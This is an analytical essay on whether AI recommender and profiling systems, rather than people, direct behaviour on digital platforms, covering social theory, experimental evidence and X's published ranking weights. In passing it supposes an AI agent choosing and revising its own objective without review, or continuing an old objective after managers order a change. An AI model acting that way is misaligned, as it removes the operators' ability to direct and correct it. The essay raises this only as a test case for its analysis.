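# Whether AI profiling systems, rather than people, now organise behaviour on digital platforms

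## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

Social networks, video apps and online shops record what their users do and run software that predicts from those records what each user will do next. The software uses the predictions to choose what each user sees and when to send notifications. Since about 1990, some philosophers and social theorists have argued that power now works less by giving people orders and more by using data to adjust their surroundings. The claim that AI profiling systems, rather than people, now organise behaviour on digital platforms developed from that work but goes further.

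The claim can be tested against an ordinary session on a feed app. Suppose that Ana, a nurse, is cooking when her phone buzzes because a friend has commented on her holiday photo. She opens the app, reads the comment and replies. Then she scrolls through the main feed, skipping a few posts before she stops at a video about sharpening knives and watches it to the end. Another video starts by itself, and she watches half of it. She likes a post by her cousin, scrolls past an advertisement for whetstones, and puts the phone down after twenty-five minutes, though she had meant to stay for one.

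Ana chose to open the app, to answer her friend, to stop at the knife video, to like her cousin's post and to leave. Software chose the minute the phone buzzed, and chose that comment over two others that had come in during the afternoon. It picked and ordered her posts from thousands of candidates and matched the whetstones to her. The video that started by itself is harder to attribute, because designers had made autoplay the default for everybody, perhaps years earlier, and software then picked which video came next. Nearly all of Ana's choices were among things that software had already put in front of her.

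A *recommender system* is a program that selects and orders items for each user from a large pool. It fills an algorithmic feed, whereas a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The system works from a *profile*, which combines the stored record of what a user has done with a learned numerical summary used to predict that user's behaviour. *Engagement* means recorded actions such as likes, replies, clicks and viewing time, so the time Ana spent watching the knife video counts even though she pressed nothing. The *objective* is the quantity that people build or train a system to increase. In outline, the software predicts how Ana would respond to each candidate post and moves the most promising ones towards the top, which doesn't require a description of her that her friends would recognise.

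European law defines profiling broadly. Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), defines it as any automated processing of personal data that uses the data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". The article specifically mentions analysing or predicting someone's performance at work, economic situation, health, personal preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location or movements. An app that guesses from Ana's viewing time whether she will watch another knife video is therefore profiling her, even if the guess is wrong or nobody acts on it. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) that human involvement "does not necessarily take the activity out of the definition".

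### Deleuze, Rouvroy and Berns, and Zuboff

The oldest of the usual sources, Deleuze's *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990), predates the public web. It builds on the historian and philosopher Michel Foucault's account of "disciplinary" societies, which trained people inside enclosed places such as schools, barracks, factories and, at the extreme, prisons. Each place had its own rules, and people started again from zero when they moved to the next. Deleuze thought that this order was giving way to one of "control", in which nobody is ever finished with anything. Training continues throughout working life, and pay changes with every contest and appraisal. He compared enclosures to moulds and described control as "modulation", like a mould that keeps changing its own shape.

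Deleuze took his most vivid example from his collaborator Félix Guattari, who imagined a city where an electronic card raises the barrier to your own street, but may not work on a given day or between certain hours. Deleuze thought the computer that tracks everyone's location mattered more than the barrier. The computer handles codes and readings, and he called what remains of the individual a "dividual", a person divisible into data. Shackell, an information scientist at Queensland University of Technology, applies the word to the smartphone, saying that you are your credit rating, search history, likes and clicks, and that each institution holds a different set.

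The comparison with a feed is perhaps too easy to draw. Deleuze wrote a few pages of diagnosis. He didn't explain how a computer would pick the next modulation, and he gave no evidence on how people would respond. He also wrote that machines are not "determining" but express the kinds of society that can produce and use them. He saw a change in capitalism behind the computer, with marketing as the new instrument of social control.

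*Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (Rouvroy and Berns, 2013) takes as its main subject the mechanism that Deleuze left out. "Governmentality" is Foucault's term for the ways in which some people direct the conduct of others. The two Belgian philosophers define the algorithmic kind as resting on the automated collection, aggregation and analysis of massive amounts of data, so as to model, anticipate and affect possible behaviour in advance. First, firms, governments and scientists store data by default, often before anyone knows what use it will serve. Most of this data consists of traces that people leave behind rather than information they hand over. Software then searches the data for correlations without starting from a hypothesis. Finally, an organisation applies the correlations to individuals, increasingly by altering their surroundings. Surroundings that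 adapt in real time can make an unwanted act unlikely to come up at all, whereas a law forbids the act but leaves people able to commit it.

Rouvroy and Berns illustrate this with the price of a flight. A traveller looks up a ticket from Brussels to Pisa, leaving in three days, and sees a price of 180 euros. She looks for something cheaper elsewhere, and when she returns half an hour later the price has gone up by 50 euros. The seller's software has profiled her as a "captive traveller", based on her browsing and her departure date, and the seller expects her to buy before the price climbs again. The ticket still costs 180 euros from another computer with a different internet address. Rouvroy and Berns name no airline and report no test, so the story does not prove that airlines do this, but it does illustrate their idea that a seller can alarm a customer into buying by reflex, without persuading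 her or asking what she wants.

Rouvroy (2013), in *The end(s) of critique*, describes the same thing as a matter of scale. The systems operate on "infra-individual data and supra-individual patterns", meaning fragments smaller than a person, such as one pause over one video, and regularities across very many people. No one asks Ana to account for herself at either scale. Rouvroy calls this "data behaviourism", a way of producing knowledge about future conduct that ignores people's motives and what they say about themselves. She concludes that such systems may make people conform less, which many surveillance scholars would dispute. People who feel watched adjust to the norm they think the watcher holds, but here they cannot make out any norm.

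The theory covers more than the legal definition. Rouvroy and Berns pointed out that the guarantees in the 1995 directive, which the GDPR later replaced, covered only data about identified or identifiable people, while profiling can run on anonymous data. The GDPR's definition also refers to personal data. Rouvroy explicitly sets aside whether the predictions are valid, or, in her words, whether "it works or not", and asks what a society gives up when it relies on them. The theory therefore does not show how much a feed changes what Ana does.

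Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, gives an economic account in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019). She begins with the logs of Google's search engine, which the company first treated as waste and then used to improve search, so the value users created went back into the service. After the dot-com crash of 2001, with investors pressing for revenue, Google began to use the logs to match advertisements to users. Zuboff calls the data beyond what the service needs "behavioral surplus". Firms use this surplus to make "prediction products", calculations of what people will do now, soon and later, and sell them to other businesses on "behavioral futures markets". Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, which fits her account, although the figures alone don't show how much of the increase came from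 behavioural data rather than from the new advertising auctions or growth in search itself.

Zuboff's longer book, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, moves from prediction to behaviour modification. According to Hafermalz's (2021) review, advertisers and the promoters of workplace analytics aim to use personal data to determine what people do, and free will and a "right to the future tense" are at stake. Zuboff's thesis is that the technique is meant to work, with the implication that people should fear it because it works, which is a much stronger claim than Rouvroy's.

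### Influence, profiles and direction

Zuboff argues that "the economic orientation is the puppet master; technology is the puppet." When Google's Eric Schmidt said in 2009 that search engines retain information for some time, she replied that surveillance capitalism retains it, not search engines, and that his phrasing presented a commercial decision as a technical necessity. In *Surveillance capitalism or democracy*, Zuboff (2022) argues that Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon control what knowledge society produces and who receives it. Rouvroy and Berns put less weight on particular firms, but they also insist that machines that learn still depend on their initial design and the intentions behind it. In the interview *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics*, Rouvroy (2020) added that industrial interests determine what the systems optimise.

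So the writers cited for the bolder conclusion do not hold it. That conclusion seems to come partly from later work that treats algorithms as actors. Pop Stefanija, for instance, calls algorithmic systems "a significant actor" in social processes and credits them with an "agentic power" over choices and life chances. The conclusion also relies on an ambiguity in the verb "govern", which Bunz (2022) points out in *How not to be governed like this by our digital technologies*. The verb can mean that someone governs us with digital technology, as an instrument of power, or that the technology itself governs us.

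Much of the confusion goes away if one takes the claim apart. It contains, at least implicitly, three assertions:

- *Influence*: automated systems substantially shape what people do online.
- *Profiles*: these systems act on profiles instead of addressing persons.
- *Direction*: the systems, and not people, are in charge of the process.

Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the rest, although they appear together in the usual accounts. Suppose a music app shows every listener the same automatically compiled list of the hundred most-played songs, and listeners play them. The list has influence, but the app consults no profile, and the staff who decided to have such a list can drop it tomorrow. Or suppose that the whetstone advertisement reached Ana because of an excellent profile, and that she bought a whetstone she had already decided to buy. The system acted on a profile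 but did not change what she did. Influence depends on the *counterfactual*, meaning what the same user would have done had the system acted differently. An accurate prediction does not reveal this and, if anything, the easiest purchases to predict are those that were going to happen anyway.

Direction can also occur without profiling or influence, though the case is more contrived. An example would be a small app whose owners hand it over to an AI agent, which picks its own objective, revises it without anyone's review and sends all users the same message, which they all ignore. Zuboff describes the reverse, in which systems use detailed profiles to influence people heavily, while company executives and their customers direct the systems. If she is right, even a large amount of evidence that feeds change behaviour would not show that people no longer direct the systems.

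### Two early objections

Daniel Black, a media scholar at Monash University, argues in *The behavior economy* (2024), an article in *The Information Society*, that Zuboff's critique undermines itself. She claims that online profiling revives behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained conduct by stimuli and responses and left out the mind. B. F. Skinner, its most famous member, regarded the autonomous inner person as a name for causes we have not yet found. Zuboff attacks this revival in defence of rational, self-determining individuals. But if people are like that, Black says, behaviourism is false and a technology built on it ought to fail. Advertisers who had paid for it could complain, but it is unclear why anyone else should worry. If the technology does work, then people are not the rational, self-determining individuals Zuboff takes them to be.

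Black also argues that behaviour, in the behaviourist's sense, is a statistical pattern in a population. Success for Google or Meta might mean that five people in a hundred buy a product where two did before, and Black holds that this means nothing at the level of a single person. That seems wrong, because if the comparison is fair, at least three of the hundred did something they would not otherwise have done, even if no one can ever tell which three.

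The dilemma is a stronger objection, but mainly to the idea that firms *determine* behaviour. People can act for reasons most of the time and still pick up a phone because it buzzed. Black grants that there is a sensible middle ground between full autonomy and mechanical response, and complains only that critics occupy both extremes at once. Zuboff could move to that middle ground if she toned down her rhetoric. She could also drop the claim that surveillance capitalism descends from behaviourism. *Are Surveillance Capitalists Behaviorists?*, a December 2020 blog post on Culture Digitally, argues that the companies are "behavioralists" and not behaviourists, because they are content to guide individuals so long as the system as a whole behaves in ways they find useful. The economics of behavioural surplus requires no more than this. The dilemma barely affects Rouvroy's position. Her "data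 behaviourism" is a thesis about how organisations produce knowledge, and she states that it leaves people's capacity for reflection unchanged.

Rouvroy had argued that profiling makes critique hard to practise, because people no longer have an occasion, such as a trial, to appear and contest the category they have been put in. Harkens (2018), in *The Ghost in the Legal Machine*, replies that profiles contain mistakes and that people can expose them. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used risk scores from a private company, Northpointe, which derived them from 137 questions and refused to disclose the calculation. Reporters at ProPublica still checked the scores against what defendants did over the following two years, and found that the scores wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Harkens wants lawyers to scrutinise algorithms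 in a similar way in court, if necessary by letting the other side rely on algorithmic evidence so that they can challenge its accuracy. Harkens also sees algorithms as tools that any political programme can use, which means that people still decide what they are used for.

Rouvroy has an answer to the point about mistakes. She and Berns had already observed that a wrong prediction becomes another data point, which improves the next version of the profile. Critics who prove that a score is inaccurate may therefore end up with a more accurate score, and still no one will have asked the defendant anything. Rouvroy thinks resistance has to start from what the data cannot capture. In *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016), a seminar transcript, she lists three such "remnants": past projects that nobody carried out, a future that has not happened, and things like misery and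 pity that no one can digitise. This is suggestive, but it gives critics very little practical guidance, whereas Harkens's method has at least produced a finding.

That method is harder to apply to a feed. A defendant in Florida has a hearing and a score recorded under their name, which can be compared with the outcome two years later. When the knife video appears on Ana's screen, there is no hearing and no score that she can see, and her watching it to the end counts as a success. To show that the system had misjudged her, or had changed her behaviour at all, a critic would first have to find out what she would have done that evening without it.

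## What evidence would support or refute it?

Nobody can rerun Ana's evening without the feed, so researchers usually give some people in a large group a different feed and compare them with the rest. These comparisons can establish a good deal about whether feeds influence behaviour and something about the role of profiles, but almost nothing about whether systems or people direct that behaviour. Each part of the claim therefore needs its own test.

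The *influence* part of the claim would gain support if researchers randomly assigned people to two different feeds and the groups then behaved clearly differently, for instance in how long they stayed or whom they followed. It would lose support if two large groups behaved almost identically over a long period, with estimates precise enough to rule out any sizeable difference. A small trial that finds no difference would not be enough, since it may have missed a real effect.

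The *profiles* part of the claim can be tested by comparing a feed that uses each person's record with the best feed that ignores it, such as a list of the most popular items. A large difference in behaviour would support the claim, while a small one would mean that profiles matter little, however much data the company holds. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model of two million Netflix subscribers' choices to estimate this difference. It estimates that replacing the current recommender with a popularity list would cut engagement by 12%, and replacing it with random titles would cut it by 16%. The popularity list therefore avoids only a quarter of the loss from random titles, and avoiding the rest depends on knowing something about the viewer. On the other hand, 88% of engagement would remain without any personalisation.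 The claim is also that systems act on profiles *instead of* addressing persons. A platform that asked users what they wanted, and followed their answers even where their viewing records suggested something else, would count against that.

Experiments on users can't test *direction*, because they measure a feed's effects on people, not who decided that it should have them. The evidence has to come from inside the company, in code, change logs, internal emails or testimony. Evidence that a system had chosen its own new objective, or kept pursuing the old one after managers ordered a change, would support the claim. Records of staff choosing the objective and the *scoring weights* (the numbers that set how much each predicted action counts in a post's score) would count against it, especially if the feed then changed as they intended. According to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System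 Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on a video platform with over 400 million daily users, the platform's business goals determine its weights. This is the right type of evidence, though it is only one remark about one company.

### Prediction and influence

Suppose a shop's system predicts that 30% of a group of 1,000 customers will click through to its winter coats this week. The shop sends a reminder to a randomly chosen half, and 150 of those 500 click. Of the 500 who got no reminder, 150 also click, because the weather has turned cold. The prediction was exactly right, but the reminder had no effect, since the click rate was 30% with or without it.

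Suppose the system predicted that 2% of a second group would click, but 6% click with a reminder and 1% click without one. The reminder changed what five customers in a hundred did, even though the prediction was poor.

Published figures often blur this difference. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, write that Netflix's recommender "drives" about 80% of viewing hours. The figure counts viewing that starts from a recommendation, and many of those viewers would have watched something anyway, or searched for the same title. By Zielnicki and colleagues' estimate, viewers faced with random titles would still watch about 84% as much. (Random titles are still recommendations, so this doesn't measure what would happen with no recommendations at all.)

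Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, studied the Amazon browsing logs of 2.1 million people. Roughly 30% of visits to product pages came through recommendation links, but they point out that someone who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might well have looked for a hat anyway. To account for this, they searched for products whose traffic had suddenly jumped while direct traffic to the items recommended beside them stayed flat, so that any extra clicks on those items were unlikely to come from a rise in demand for them. Using more than 4,000 such products, they concluded that at least 75% of the visits made through recommendations would probably have happened without them.

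All of these cases share a confound, because taste causes both the feed and the behaviour. Ana likes cooking, so she watches cooking videos, and the system shows her the knife video as a result. She then watches it to the end, at least partly because she likes cooking. People who are shown knife videos would therefore watch more of them than other people do, even if the feed had no effect.

Zielnicki and colleagues compared a viewer whom the system had chosen to recommend a title to with an average viewer who did not get the recommendation. Taste accounted for 51.3% of the difference in their chances of watching, since the system picks people who were already more likely to watch. A further 41.9% arose because the chosen viewers respond more strongly to the recommendation than others would. Only 6.8% came from the effect that a recommendation has on any viewer. These shares depend on the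 model's assumption that, after accounting for everything the system knew about a viewer, the remaining variation in recommendations is as good as random, but the model's predictions agreed fairly well with a separate randomised experiment.

Random assignment removes the confound without any such assumption. If a coin toss decides who gets which feed, the result is unrelated to whether someone likes cooking, so in a large trial each group will contain about the same share of keen cooks. The same is true of every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. If the groups' behaviour then differs by more than chance would produce, the difference in feeds is the cause.

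### Who gets to toss the coin

Platforms are in the best position to test how much their profiling systems shape behaviour. In an *A/B test*, staff randomly assign users to one of two versions of the live service. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix, report one with more than 8.5 million subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept a frozen recommender while the other received every update. Tests of this size can detect very small effects, and staff can record what people saw as well as what they clicked. But this one compared a newer recommender with a slightly older one, so it doesn't measure the effect of having a recommender at all. The company also chose the question, and outsiders cannot repeat the test.

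Researchers can run feed-switching trials without the company's help by using settings that the platform already offers. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid nearly 5,000 users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in 2023. Because X took no part, the researchers had to rely on most users' own reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed, and 85% said they mostly or always had. Switching feeds also changes several things at once, because the algorithmic feed adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and reorders the rest. A difference between the groups is good evidence of influence, but it can't show how much of the difference came from profiles.

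Researchers can use a browser extension to isolate the effect of one change to a feed. Volunteers install the extension, which reorders, labels or hides posts after the platform has sent them. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a guide to doing this without a platform's help, but the developers had evaluated their extension only on desktop computers, whereas Ana uses a phone. An extension also cannot change what the platform sends, and people willing to install one may be unusual.

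Researchers can test a recommender with automated accounts instead of people. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran pairs of new accounts that scrolled through 250 videos a session and differed in one respect, such as how long they watched certain videos. If the two feeds diverge by more than the usual noise, the recommender is reacting to that difference. This is direct evidence of profiling, but it can't show whether feeds influence people, because a script has no habits to change. The findings also go out of date quickly. An audit from about three and a half years earlier, which the team tried to reproduce, had found that following an account mattered most, but in early 2025 watching videos mattered most. A different choice of metric could also produce completely different findings. Records obtained from TikTok suggested that the recommender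 may have ignored some of the bots' likes and follows.

In data donation studies, people request their own records from a platform under the GDPR and give them to researchers. The records show what people saw and did in ordinary use, which scripted accounts cannot imitate. But these studies have no comparison group, so researchers cannot separate the effect of profiling from the effect of users' own tastes.

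Code audits mainly provide evidence about direction. A platform's ranking code can show which predicted actions count towards a post's score, and how heavily, but not how users respond. A published copy, such as the one X released in 2023, may also differ from the code the company runs.

In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) rated several of these experimental designs, along with surveys and simulations, on nine properties. No established method rated high on realism and at least moderate on all three of independence from the platform, reproducibility and control. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements on a three-step scale, but the pattern seems right. The researchers propose running trials on open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build a working feed and offer it to real users. That would make access easier, though a result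 from Bluesky may not hold on TikTok.

### What short trials on individuals miss

Even a well-run trial can miss a real effect, partly because effects may persist after the algorithm is switched off. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning X's algorithm on shifted some political opinions, while turning it off had no comparable effect. Their explanation is that people start to follow accounts the algorithm shows them and keep following them afterwards. A trial that only removes the algorithm therefore compares two groups that it has already influenced. They acknowledge that the result could instead arise because people who had previously chosen the chronological feed differed in some way that the survey did not capture. Past influence can also remain in the profile that the system keeps on each user. For this reason, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* used a temporary,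 narrowly targeted campaign to separate the recommender's later updating from short-run persuasion.

A trial that changes individual users' feeds also leaves the algorithm selecting posts for everyone else. Suppose Ana switches to a chronological feed for a month. The people she follows still write for an audience that the algorithm selects, and they have learned which posts it rewards. If that has made their posts angrier, people in both arms of the trial read angrier posts, and the trial finds no difference between the arms, however large the effect. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, tried to estimate such collective effects by simulation. They fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, then gave every simulated user a chronological feed. In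 every month they simulated, attention spread over more accounts and audiences became less segregated. However, the model takes the politicians' and outlets' posts as given, so it leaves out the possibility that they would have written something else if everyone had a chronological feed.

Slow changes are the hardest to detect. In its summary of the X trial, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may shift quickly, while deeper political identities may take much longer to change than an experiment of several weeks allows. The same could be true of reading habits, or of what a teenager comes to see as normal.

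These limits make a null result weaker evidence against the theory, but not evidence for it. If a theorist answers every null result by saying that the real effect is slower or occurs more in groups than in individuals, the theory is no longer testable. A fairer response would be to name a trial that could settle the question, such as one that randomises whole towns or schools for several years, and to treat the question as open until someone runs it.

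### Performative power

So far "influence" has meant the effect of one particular change. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a firm *could* change what its users do:

$$P := \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{dist}\left(z(u), z_f(u)\right)\right]$$

$U$ is the set of users, and $F$ is the set of actions open to the firm, such as deploying a different ranking model. The recorded behaviour of user $u$ is $z(u)$ as things stand and would be $z_f(u)$ under action $f$. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. The formula takes the mean over all users and then the supremum (sup) over the actions in $F$, so performative power is the largest average change per user that the firm could cause with one of those actions.

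Suppose an app has four users and could do one of two things, and we measure the minutes of cooking videos watched per day.

| User | Now | Autoplay off | Cooking videos first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 25 |
| Ben | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Dev | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Average change, ignoring sign | – | 4 | 7.5 |

Performative power is 7.5 minutes here. A researcher who could test only the autoplay change would know that it is at least 4 minutes, because the effect of any one action is a lower bound. In practice, nobody can observe two columns for the same person. A randomised trial gives the difference between group averages. For the cooking change, this is only 2.5 minutes, which is a valid but loose lower bound because Ben gets bored and his drop cancels part of the others' gains.

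Performative power complicates the contrast between prediction and influence. Hardt and colleagues distinguish learning, in which a firm fits its predictions to people as they are, from steering, in which it moves them towards behaviour it prefers. A firm with little performative power can only learn, but one with a lot of it might make its users easier to predict, so an accurate forecast would partly result from influence. In their theoretical market model, a firm's power rises with its ability to personalise and falls with competition, reaching zero if two firms offer perfect substitutes. Real platforms are rarely that interchangeable, partly because people's friends are on one and not the other.

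Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, tested the idea in a field experiment on search engines. They built a Chrome extension called Powermeter, which rearranged the results page at random each time a participant searched. It added a delay of about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. Over five months, 85 participants produced 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all of them on Google. When the extension swapped the first two results, the share of clicks going to Google's original top result fell from 43% to 24%. When it swapped the first and third, the original top result lost more than half of its clicks. Whichever result was first got the most clicks on average, but Google's original top result got more clicks in that position than its replacements did, so people were responding to relevance as well as position.

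The drop of 19 percentage points is a lower bound on Google's performative power over clicks on the top result, because ads and shopping boxes add to the effect. On the 3.2% of searches where a shopping box appeared, ads, boxes and a one-place demotion together reduced clicks on the top result by 66%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, work through a hypothetical example of a price-comparison site. If 80% of the site's search referrals come from Google, 70% of those arrive while the site ranks first or second, and the average loss over the two positions is 53%, Google can redirect about 30% of the site's search referrals (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53). The 80% and 70% figures are assumptions, although the European Commission had reported that Google's share of traffic to such sites was up to 82%. The layout of Google's results has also changed since the experiment. *Measuring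 Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites research in which Google's AI-written summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

This is strong evidence of influence because the assignment was random and the effect was large. However, the participants were acquaintances and other contacts of the researchers, so the exact percentages may not apply to the public. Extending the result from single searches to Google's whole user base also assumes that one person's clicks do not affect another's. That is reasonable for search, where people do not see each other's clicks, but much less so for a feed where likes and replies are visible. The extension made its swaps without using anyone's profile, so the experiment shows that a ranking can redirect people without using any information about them.

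## How does a feed turn a record of behaviour into a ranking?

Unlike Powermeter, a social media feed uses the viewer's record from the first step. This is easiest to follow on X, formerly Twitter, because the company has published much of the code for For You, its default algorithmic feed. X first released the current system's code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). On 13 August it added the scoring weights and the code it uses to train and run its ranking model. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that this made the public code roughly 10 to 15 times larger. X has withheld some parts, including the live model's learned parameters, so outsiders can study how the feed works but cannot reproduce the one Ana sees.

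### From the record to a few thousand candidates

Suppose Ana's app is X and she opens For You. According to X's May documentation (X, 2026), the software first loads her engagement history, a sequence of recent actions such as likes, replies and shares, and other data, such as the list of accounts she follows. It then collects candidate posts from two main sources. One, called Thunder, keeps recent posts from all users in memory and returns those from accounts Ana follows, so her cousin's post would come from there. The other is part of Phoenix, X's machine-learning component, and searches posts from the whole platform. The knife video would come from Phoenix if Ana doesn't follow the person who made it.

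Phoenix has millions of posts to search and can't examine each one closely while Ana waits, so it compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place similar users and posts close together. One neural network turns Ana's data and history into an embedding, and a second does the same for every post. To measure how well Ana and a post match, Phoenix multiplies the numbers in the same positions and adds up the results, which is called taking the dot product.

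Suppose each list had only two numbers, with Ana at (0.9, 0.2), the knife video at (0.8, 0.1) and a football clip at (0.1, 0.9). The knife video's match with Ana is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, while the football clip's is 0.27, so Phoenix would retrieve the knife video first. Real lists are much longer, and even the small demonstration model that X released in May uses 256 numbers. The training process sets all of these numbers without anyone labelling one "cooking" and another "sport", and a single number may have no meaning that a person could name.

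Ana's own list partly changes with her behaviour. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code whose author read it with the help of AI, found that Phoenix combines a lasting embedding for each user with that user's recent actions. If Ana spent an evening watching knife videos, Phoenix would retrieve different posts for her the next day, but it would keep what it had already learned about her.

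The two sources, with some smaller ones, yield a few thousand candidates. Before scoring them, the software removes duplicates, Ana's own posts, posts she has already seen and posts that are too old. It also removes posts from accounts she has blocked or muted, and posts containing a word she has muted. These block and mute filters apply regardless of predictions, so if Ana mutes the word "knife", the software removes every post containing it, even one she would probably have enjoyed.

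### Predicting each action

The remaining candidates go to a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted this one from Grok-1, a language model made by its sister company xAI. Phoenix uses the sequence of Ana's past actions to predict what she would do with each candidate, much as a language model uses a sequence of words to predict what comes next.

Phoenix makes many separate predictions about each post rather than a single estimate of "relevance". It estimates how likely Ana is to like the post, reply, repost it, open the photo, follow the author, choose "not interested", mute or block the author, or report the post. It also estimates how many seconds she would spend looking at it (*dwell time*). X's documentation from May lists fifteen predictions, while *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty in the August code. The difference probably reflects both the later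 version and different ways of counting.

X designed the transformer so that candidates can't affect one another's predictions. The knife video gets the same probabilities whether it competes with football clips or with other knife videos, so the software can reuse the results. After a fresh request, it stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, and if Ana refreshes within that time, it can use them without running the model again. A like she gave a minute ago may therefore have no effect on the next screen.

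X states that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". In older recommenders, engineers decided, for example, that the age of an account or the number of friends two people share should count, and wrote that into the program. With Phoenix, nobody had to write a rule that people who cook are interested in knives. X's description seems reasonable for the prediction stage, but the later stages use many numbers set by hand.

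These predictions don't measure the feed's influence. P(reply), the probability of a reply, includes replies Ana would have written anyway, so a post she would have looked up herself can outrank one she would never have found without the feed. The August code includes a way to measure that influence. It assigns every pair of a post and a viewer to one of 100 fixed groups, and staff can run an experiment by withholding the posts from viewers in a chosen percentage of those groups. The published settings put that percentage at zero.

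### The weighted sum

To rank the posts, the software has to turn all these predictions into one number. It multiplies each prediction by a scoring weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{Score} = \sum_{i} \text{weight}_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

For dwell time, the expected number of seconds takes the place of a probability. The scoring weights are ordinary constants in a settings file, unlike the learned parameters inside Phoenix, which come from training. These were the main ones in August 2026:

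| Predicted action | Scoring weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the post's link | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quote the post | 5 |
| Send it by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Open an external link | 0.2 |
| Dwell, per second | 0.004 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Most of these figures come from a Russian-language news report, Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like"). *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the same weights for likes, replies, copied links and reports, and is the source for the dwell figure. Business Insider, in a third reading, also found weights of about 20 for a copied link and about 5 for a reply.

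Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one particular viewer will take a given action, and the sum doesn't include the number of likes or reports a post already has. Many people misunderstood this at first, and X added a note to the code the day after the release to correct them. Social Media Today, passing on Business Insider's findings, described replies as worth around 5 points "per action", as if a post collected points whenever someone responded. On the same reading, one report would cancel 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5), a figure that circulated widely.

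The weight for reports is so large because reports are so rare. According to Antipov, the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If it were exactly a thousand times lower, the report term would subtract 0.234 from an average post's score for every 0.5 that the like term added. The report term would therefore cancel a little under half of the like term, even though the weight for reports is 468 times the size of the weight for likes.

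Past actions still affect ranking, but less directly. When somebody reports a post, Phoenix uses the report as data for later predictions. According to X's comments in the code, the effect falls mainly on people who behave like the person who reported it. The report counts for ranking only if that person came across the post in their home feed. A group that shared a link in a chat and reported the post together should therefore have much less effect on ranking than its members might hope. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* rightly cautions that coordinated reports could still affect moderation or other systems outside the formula.

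Several of the weights have changed since August. Mick, a user who goes through each release with Anthropic's model Claude, put the weight for a like at 0.708 in an early December thread, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. According to the thread, the weight for "not interested" had moved in four steps from −43.2 to −55.72, and the weight for a report was still −234. After Twitter published an earlier version of its code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute observed that platforms tend to adjust their weights frequently. Twitter had already updated its file once by then.

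### Two posts compared

An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Post A is a photo of a cake by Ana's cousin. Post B is from a stranger who thinks nurses are overpaid. Phoenix predicts that Ana is more likely to like A, but that she is more likely to reply to B and would spend longer looking at it. It also predicts that she is five times as likely to report B as A, though still very unlikely to report it. The example uses the August weights and ignores every other term.

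| Term | Weight | Prediction for A | Added to A | Prediction for B | Added to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.250 |
| Dwell | 0.004 | 20 seconds | 0.080 | 30 seconds | 0.120 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.0005 | −0.117 |
| **Score** | | | **0.157** | | **0.273** |

Post B wins by 0.116 because the reply term favours it by 0.200. If someone at X cut the weight for replies from 5 to 1, post A's score would fall to 0.117 and post B's to 0.073. Post A, the cake, would then come first, although neither Ana nor Phoenix's predictions about her had changed. The order switches when the weight for replies drops below about 2.1. Raising only the weight for likes, to its December value of 0.708, would leave post B ahead by 0.281 to 0.177.

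This suggests that a profile alone doesn't determine a ranking, even when the predictions are perfect. The same record of Ana's behaviour can produce either order, depending on a number that is the same for every user. Over time the predictions would probably change too, because people would see fewer provocative posts and some authors would stop writing them.

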